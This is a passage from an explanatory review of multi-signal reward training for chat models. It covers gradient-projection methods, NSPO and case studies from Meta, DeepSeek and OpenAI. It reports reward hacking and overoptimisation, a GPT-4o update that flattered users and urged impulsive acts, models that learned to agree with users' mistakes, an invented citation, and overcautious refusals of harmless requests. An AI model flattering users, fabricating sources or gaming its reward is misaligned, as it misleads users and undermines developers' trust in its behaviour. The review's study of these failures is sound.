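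The headline figure, an average of the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, is less reliable. OGPSA raises it from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. SimpleQA strongly affects this average because its starting scores are so low that two or three points count as a change of 75% or more. It accounts for about 86% of Qwen's improvement. Without SimpleQA, the result for Llama reverses, and OGPSA lowers the average gain from 31.4% to 28.6%. On Llama, OGPSA also raised IFEval from 43.3 to 57.7, still well below the starting score of 67.3, while WildChat safety fell from 59.4 to 45.8.

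In other runs with Qwen and DPO, the protection depended on which direction was protected and whether the directions were updated during training. Unprotected training lowered SimpleQA accuracy from 3.33% to 1.57%. Protecting only the truthfulness direction kept accuracy at 3.17%, while protecting only the helpfulness direction left it at 1.94%. When the directions were estimated once and never updated, accuracy fell to 1.50%, no better than without protection. This fits the concern that a direction that is safe at the start of training can become harmful later.

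Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the signals inside the network instead. Each layer multiplies its input $k$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta k = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta)\,k = Wk$$

and the layer's output for that input doesn't change. The arithmetic is the same as before. With $k = (0.6, 0.8)$, the update $(1, 0)$ changes the output by 0.6, and the trimmed update $(0.64, -0.48)$ changes it by zero. Unlike OGPSA's guarantee, this one holds for steps of any size. If every layer follows the rule, the inputs to later layers stay the same too, so the model treats the sampled texts exactly as it did before.

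Real texts use every direction at least slightly, so the method, NSPO, lets the update move in directions that are hardly used in its sample of 1,000 common-sense, maths and code examples. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models using GRPO, with a safety classifier as the only reward and no KL penalty.

The most informative experiment in the NSPO paper keeps the reward the same and changes only how the model's general abilities are protected. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety. NSPO kept most of the safety and most of the general abilities. The comparison includes only one strength of KL penalty, which the paper reports as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so a better-chosen penalty might have brought GRPO closer to NSPO.

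NSPO doesn't remove the trade-off either. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved general ability better but made the models less safe, since protecting more directions leaves fewer for safety training to change.

### When alignment is the thing to protect

The same methods can protect good behaviour while a model learns a new skill. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven of them in *Selective Generalization*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which normally makes a model behave badly on other subjects too. They used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to confine the bad behaviour to medicine.

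Simply mixing the alignment examples into the training data didn't help, and general alignment fell slightly. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned the medical task less well. The two best methods were DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and a KL penalty computed on the alignment examples instead of the usual prompts the model is training on. A broader set of alignment examples also worked better when simply mixed in, so part of the problem was the choice of data.

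The second experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, every answer a user proposed was correct, and the assistant agreed with it. The model got better at maths but also started agreeing with wrong answers, including on geography and medicine. The protective examples showed the assistant correcting users about capital cities. Here gradient projection gave the best combination of maths ability and honesty, though the results varied widely across six runs.

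The capital-city examples didn't stop the model from agreeing with users' mistakes on every subject. On questions about common divisors, only examples that corrected wrong common divisors worked. Azarbal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy task where a model learned to match words and positions to colours. Retraining it on words for positive emotions destroyed its accuracy on every other category. Adding one word from another category usually restored the right colours for that word but not for the rest of its category.

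### What protection leaves unfixed

If a developer samples only maths and code, the model may therefore lose an ability nobody thought to sample, such as the ability to do Yuan's routing task. Weight averaging doesn't require a list of abilities, but the developer still chooses the mixture by testing only some abilities.

Protection also doesn't correct a wrong reward. In the three-answer example, training would still favour answer C, with its invented citation, even if maths and code were protected, because a model can learn to invent citations without getting worse at either. Averaging the weights would probably make C less common, but only by undoing part of the training, including changes that were right. A second signal that detects invented citations addresses the error directly.

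Protection is also not normally meant to raise a neglected quality above its starting level. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, training with an ordinary reward model lost one IFEval point, so perfect protection would have recovered only that point, whereas the hybrid reward with code checks gained 12 points.

### How these remedies compare with hybrid objectives

Niu and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they compare NSPO with several methods that use both helpfulness and safety signals, including Safe RLHF, MoCAN and BFPO. MoCAN calculates the weight on safety in advance, then trains on pairs ranked by the combined reward. BFPO uses a single loss whose target for each pair depends on which answer is more helpful and which answers are safe. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench (lower is better) and accuracy on GSM8K maths problems.

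| Method | Llama: harmful | Llama: maths | Qwen: harmful | Qwen: maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 7.5 | 75.4 | 13.8 | 81.7 |
| DPO, safety only | 5.7 | 62.6 | 18.3 | 80.7 |
| Safe RLHF | 41.3 | 51.7 | 32.3 | 75.3 |
| MoCAN | 6.8 | 75.0 | 17.8 | 81.7 |
| BFPO | 4.2 | 78.3 | 11.3 | 83.9 |
| NSPO | 0.2 | 76.4 | 0.5 | 82.0 |

Across both models, NSPO was safer than BFPO in 13 of 14 comparisons, while BFPO scored higher on general ability in 10 of 14. Most differences in ability were small, but on AlpacaEval, Llama lost 2.9 points with NSPO and gained 1.1 with BFPO. So the best hybrid method here had little or no tax on most tests and improved the model on several.

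NSPO's safety lead may not come from the projection. NSPO trained on fresh answers scored by a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier, whereas BFPO and MoCAN trained on fixed pairs. GRPO without protection also produced very safe models. The Safe RLHF result is even harder to interpret. The method is designed to limit harm, but it made harmful answers more than five times as common on Llama, which suggests that the training went wrong. None of the 14 benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, a problem that a helpfulness signal might prevent.

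*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) compares model merging with mixtures of training data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, including one mixture chosen by a reward model that scores several qualities. The merged models had been trained for different qualities, so merging them also combined signals. SAVeR² both changes the reward and protects reasoning, so it is hard to tell which of the two kept its tax low.

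No published study appears to have compared a single reward and a hybrid reward, each with and without protection, using the same starting model, prompts and training algorithm. In OrthAlign, restricting updates made MODPO, a hybrid method, both safer and more helpful. This suggests that protection and hybrid rewards can work together, but it doesn't show whether a protected single reward would have done just as well.

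## What happened when companies combined signals in their chat assistants?

Companies that release chat assistants train them on many signals at once, usually with far more data than academic experiments use. Their reports describe methods that worked well enough to release, and occasionally a failure. The reports rarely show which signal caused a result, because a new version of an assistant tends to differ from the old one in many ways.

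### One reward for each prompt

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is an early example. Meta found that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, so it trained a separate reward model for each. For each response, training used one of the two scores rather than their sum. It used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

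Under this rule, the balanced answer R to the medicine question never ranks first. If the developers tag the question as a safety prompt, the near-refusal Q ranks first with its safety score of 0.90. If they don't, P ranks first with its helpfulness score of 0.95, because its safety score of exactly 0.15 is not below the threshold. If P's safety score were 0.14, its reward would drop from 0.95 to 0.14 and R would rank first.

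The Llama 2 team also varied the amount of safety data while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. With more safety data, the model handled risky prompts better and its average helpfulness score hardly changed. But it also refused more harmless requests, a loss that didn't show up in the average.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simpler rule for its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and this alone determines which reward model scores the answer. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scores the reasoning too. For maths, coding and logic, verifiers check the answer and its format.

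DeepSeek found that training on the helpfulness reward model could damage other abilities. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. To limit this alignment tax, the developers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-R1* also includes a controlled test of an added signal. An earlier model, R1-Zero, was trained only with rewards for correctness and format. It became very good at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the language consistent, while the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Maths scores were about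 the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was clearly more sycophantic than the one it replaced. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

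According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already trained on several reward signals, and it believes the changes together weakened the main one, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

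An added signal can do this even if the main signal goes on scoring every answer exactly as before. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the honest answer leads by

$$0.1(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.1 - 0.5w$$

The table shows how often the best policy flatters, if the reference model gives each answer half the time and $\beta = 0.05$.

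| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer's lead | Flattering answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | 73% |

At a weight of 0.1, the honest answer still has the higher total, but flattery has more than doubled. The same arithmetic could explain why OpenAI's changes looked beneficial when tested one at a time. If three changes each cut the honest answer's lead by 0.05, any one alone would produce 27% flattery, and all three together would produce 73%.

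Here the added signal made a quality worse because it measured approval, and users sometimes approve of flattery. By contrast, the code checks that Weng and colleagues added measured what their other signals had missed.

The case doesn't show how much of the harm came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no comparison with a version trained without that reward. It also noted that memory can make sycophancy worse. In a shorter statement from 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also listed thumbs ratings among the signals it uses to teach its models, so the data may not have been entirely new to training.

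*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI defends the signal as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that reason supports using thumbs-down data more than thumbs-up data.

OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its tests before the launch. Results were generally good in its standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with other users'. But OpenAI's A/B tests partly measure thumbs ratings, so this one could have had the same bias as the new reward. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

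OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. These measures would help OpenAI catch a bad model, but they don't address how to choose the rewards. On rewards, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had promised only to refine the company's training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

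### User signals at Meta

Meta has published a much fuller account of training with signals from users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people use the characters. The main reward model learned from comparisons by trained annotators. Smaller models learned from real conversations to predict a user's next action, such as replying within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up.

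In a small study, the predictions for these two signals correlated highly with the main reward model's scores and trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, the version that failed. Compared with the version before it, version 12 hardly changed regular use (+0.05%) and reduced the amount of use by 2.9%. The previous release had raised them by 4.5% and 18.2%. If the predictions rose for version 12 too, they had the same error as the main reward model and could not have been used to detect the failure.

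Nie and colleagues blame overoptimisation of the reward model. On conversations from the public, it scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when 50–65% was typical of successful versions. On internal conversations the figure was only 43.7%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning, and tries to keep the win rate below 65%. The next three versions stayed within this limit and engagement rose again. But only eight versions went through public A/B tests and one failed, so the exact limit is based on very little data. Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and data after version 12, partly to reduce emojis.

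The team found four biases in the models that predict user behaviour:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. A model trained on these ratings favours long answers over useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common, so the model learns to reward pleasantries and flattery.
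- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A model can therefore predict ratings from the topic without judging the answer.
- The models pay too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little to the latest answer.

The first two biases would directly push a policy towards worse answers. The other two work differently in GRPO, where every answer in a group follows the same conversation. A bonus for romantic role-play goes to the whole group, so subtracting the group's average removes it. But the model has still learned less than it should about the quality of answers.

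Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues did not use the predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Instead, the predictions help rank several answers that existing models have already written, and the new model learns to imitate the best ones. An answer can still win because of a bias, but the new model can't find new ways to exploit that bias over thousands of training steps. This approach seems sensible, but the A/B tests they report compare other things, such as prompts and training algorithms, and none isolates the effect of the user signals. They also don't state whether version 12's reward included the predictions.

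Removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the policy's answers. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis before the reward model scored an answer, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy copied and amplified the style of earlier messages. Another explanation is that answers with emojis also tend to have wording that the reward model scores highly. In that case, the covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues implies that a trait can spread even if it is never shown to the reward model.

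Meta's model also lost some general ability. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored lower than its baseline, Llama 3 70B, on all eight benchmarks compared. Six scores fell by between 1.7 and 7.4 points, while the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by 17.5 and the score on MBPP, a coding test, fell by 19.4. These losses occurred even though Meta mixed Llama's own training data into the fine-tuning to protect such scores. The comparison covers all of Meta's fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from rewarding engagement.

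Besides comparing answers, annotators marked those that broke a character's instructions and rewrote them when necessary. This added feedback may have helped the model follow instructions. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers that broke instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, while engagement generally rose. Nie and colleagues credit the annotation process, but they didn't train a version without it for comparison.

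### Verifiers, rubrics and specialists

In recent technical reports, companies mostly use verifiers for tasks with checkable answers and judges for the rest. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the reward for reasoning and tool-use tasks combines a check of the result, a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. For general requests, each prompt has its own rubric, which a judge applies. DeepSeek trained the model on all these tasks in a single stage of reinforcement learning, which it said balances the different abilities and avoids the forgetting caused by training on them one after another.

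That stage used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the size of a reward still mattered. DeepSeek also found that the best strength of the KL penalty depends on the subject, and that maths can do better with a weak penalty or none. A hybrid objective with one fixed $\beta$ for every task may therefore protect some abilities too little or limit improvement in others.

Other developers score the same response with several kinds of signal. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that handles images and text, and a weighted sum of three rewards, for the answer, the reasoning and the format. Each reward is 0 or 1, and the weights add up to 1. A response with a wrong answer can still earn part of the total reward for sound reasoning and a correct format.

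*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives more detail about how it weights its signals. Its model predicts what a computer environment will show after an agent acts, so it is not a chat assistant. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the average is multiplied by 5 to give a score from 5 to 25. Some tasks also have a verifier, which gives 0 or 25. The developers weight the judge's score and the verifier's score 9 to 1, and describe the verifier as an anchor that reduces reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in the judge.

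If the ratio gives the weights in a sum, failing the verifier lowers the total by 2.5. Each point lost on one of the judge's five qualities lowers it by 0.9, so a prediction could make up for a failed check by gaining three points across the rubric. A weight this small discourages hacking only when the judge's overrating of a bad prediction adds less than 2.5 to the total.

DeepSeek has since changed its approach. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced the mixed stage of reinforcement learning with *on-policy distillation*. It first trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own prompts and rewards. A single final model then wrote answers and learned to match the specialists' token probabilities on them, by minimising

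$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. DeepSeek says this avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixed reinforcement learning or from merging models' weights. Six months earlier it had credited mixed training with balancing abilities well. Its account of the new method includes no run that compares the two on the same starting model, and the new models differ from V3.2 in much else, so their scores can't settle which approach is better.

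If the weights add up to one and every specialist applies to a prompt, the sum in the formula is smallest when $\pi$ is proportional to $\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$. Shi and colleagues compute this same product of policies while generating an answer. Distillation puts it into one model, which takes less compute to run.

DeepSeek mostly uses the method differently, training the final model to follow the maths specialist on maths prompts and the coding specialist on coding prompts. This may reduce interference between subjects, but conflicts between qualities of a single answer remain in each specialist's reward. To handle the conflict between accuracy and length, DeepSeek trained specialists with different length penalties and gave the final model three levels of reasoning effort, so users can choose a long answer when a problem needs one.

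*DeepSeek-V4* also does not use ordinary reward models. For tasks without checkable answers, the policy judges responses using a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this method produces very robust scores and needs few human labels. But a model that grades its own work may overrate answers containing mistakes it tends to make, and a detailed rubric will catch only the mistakes its criteria cover.
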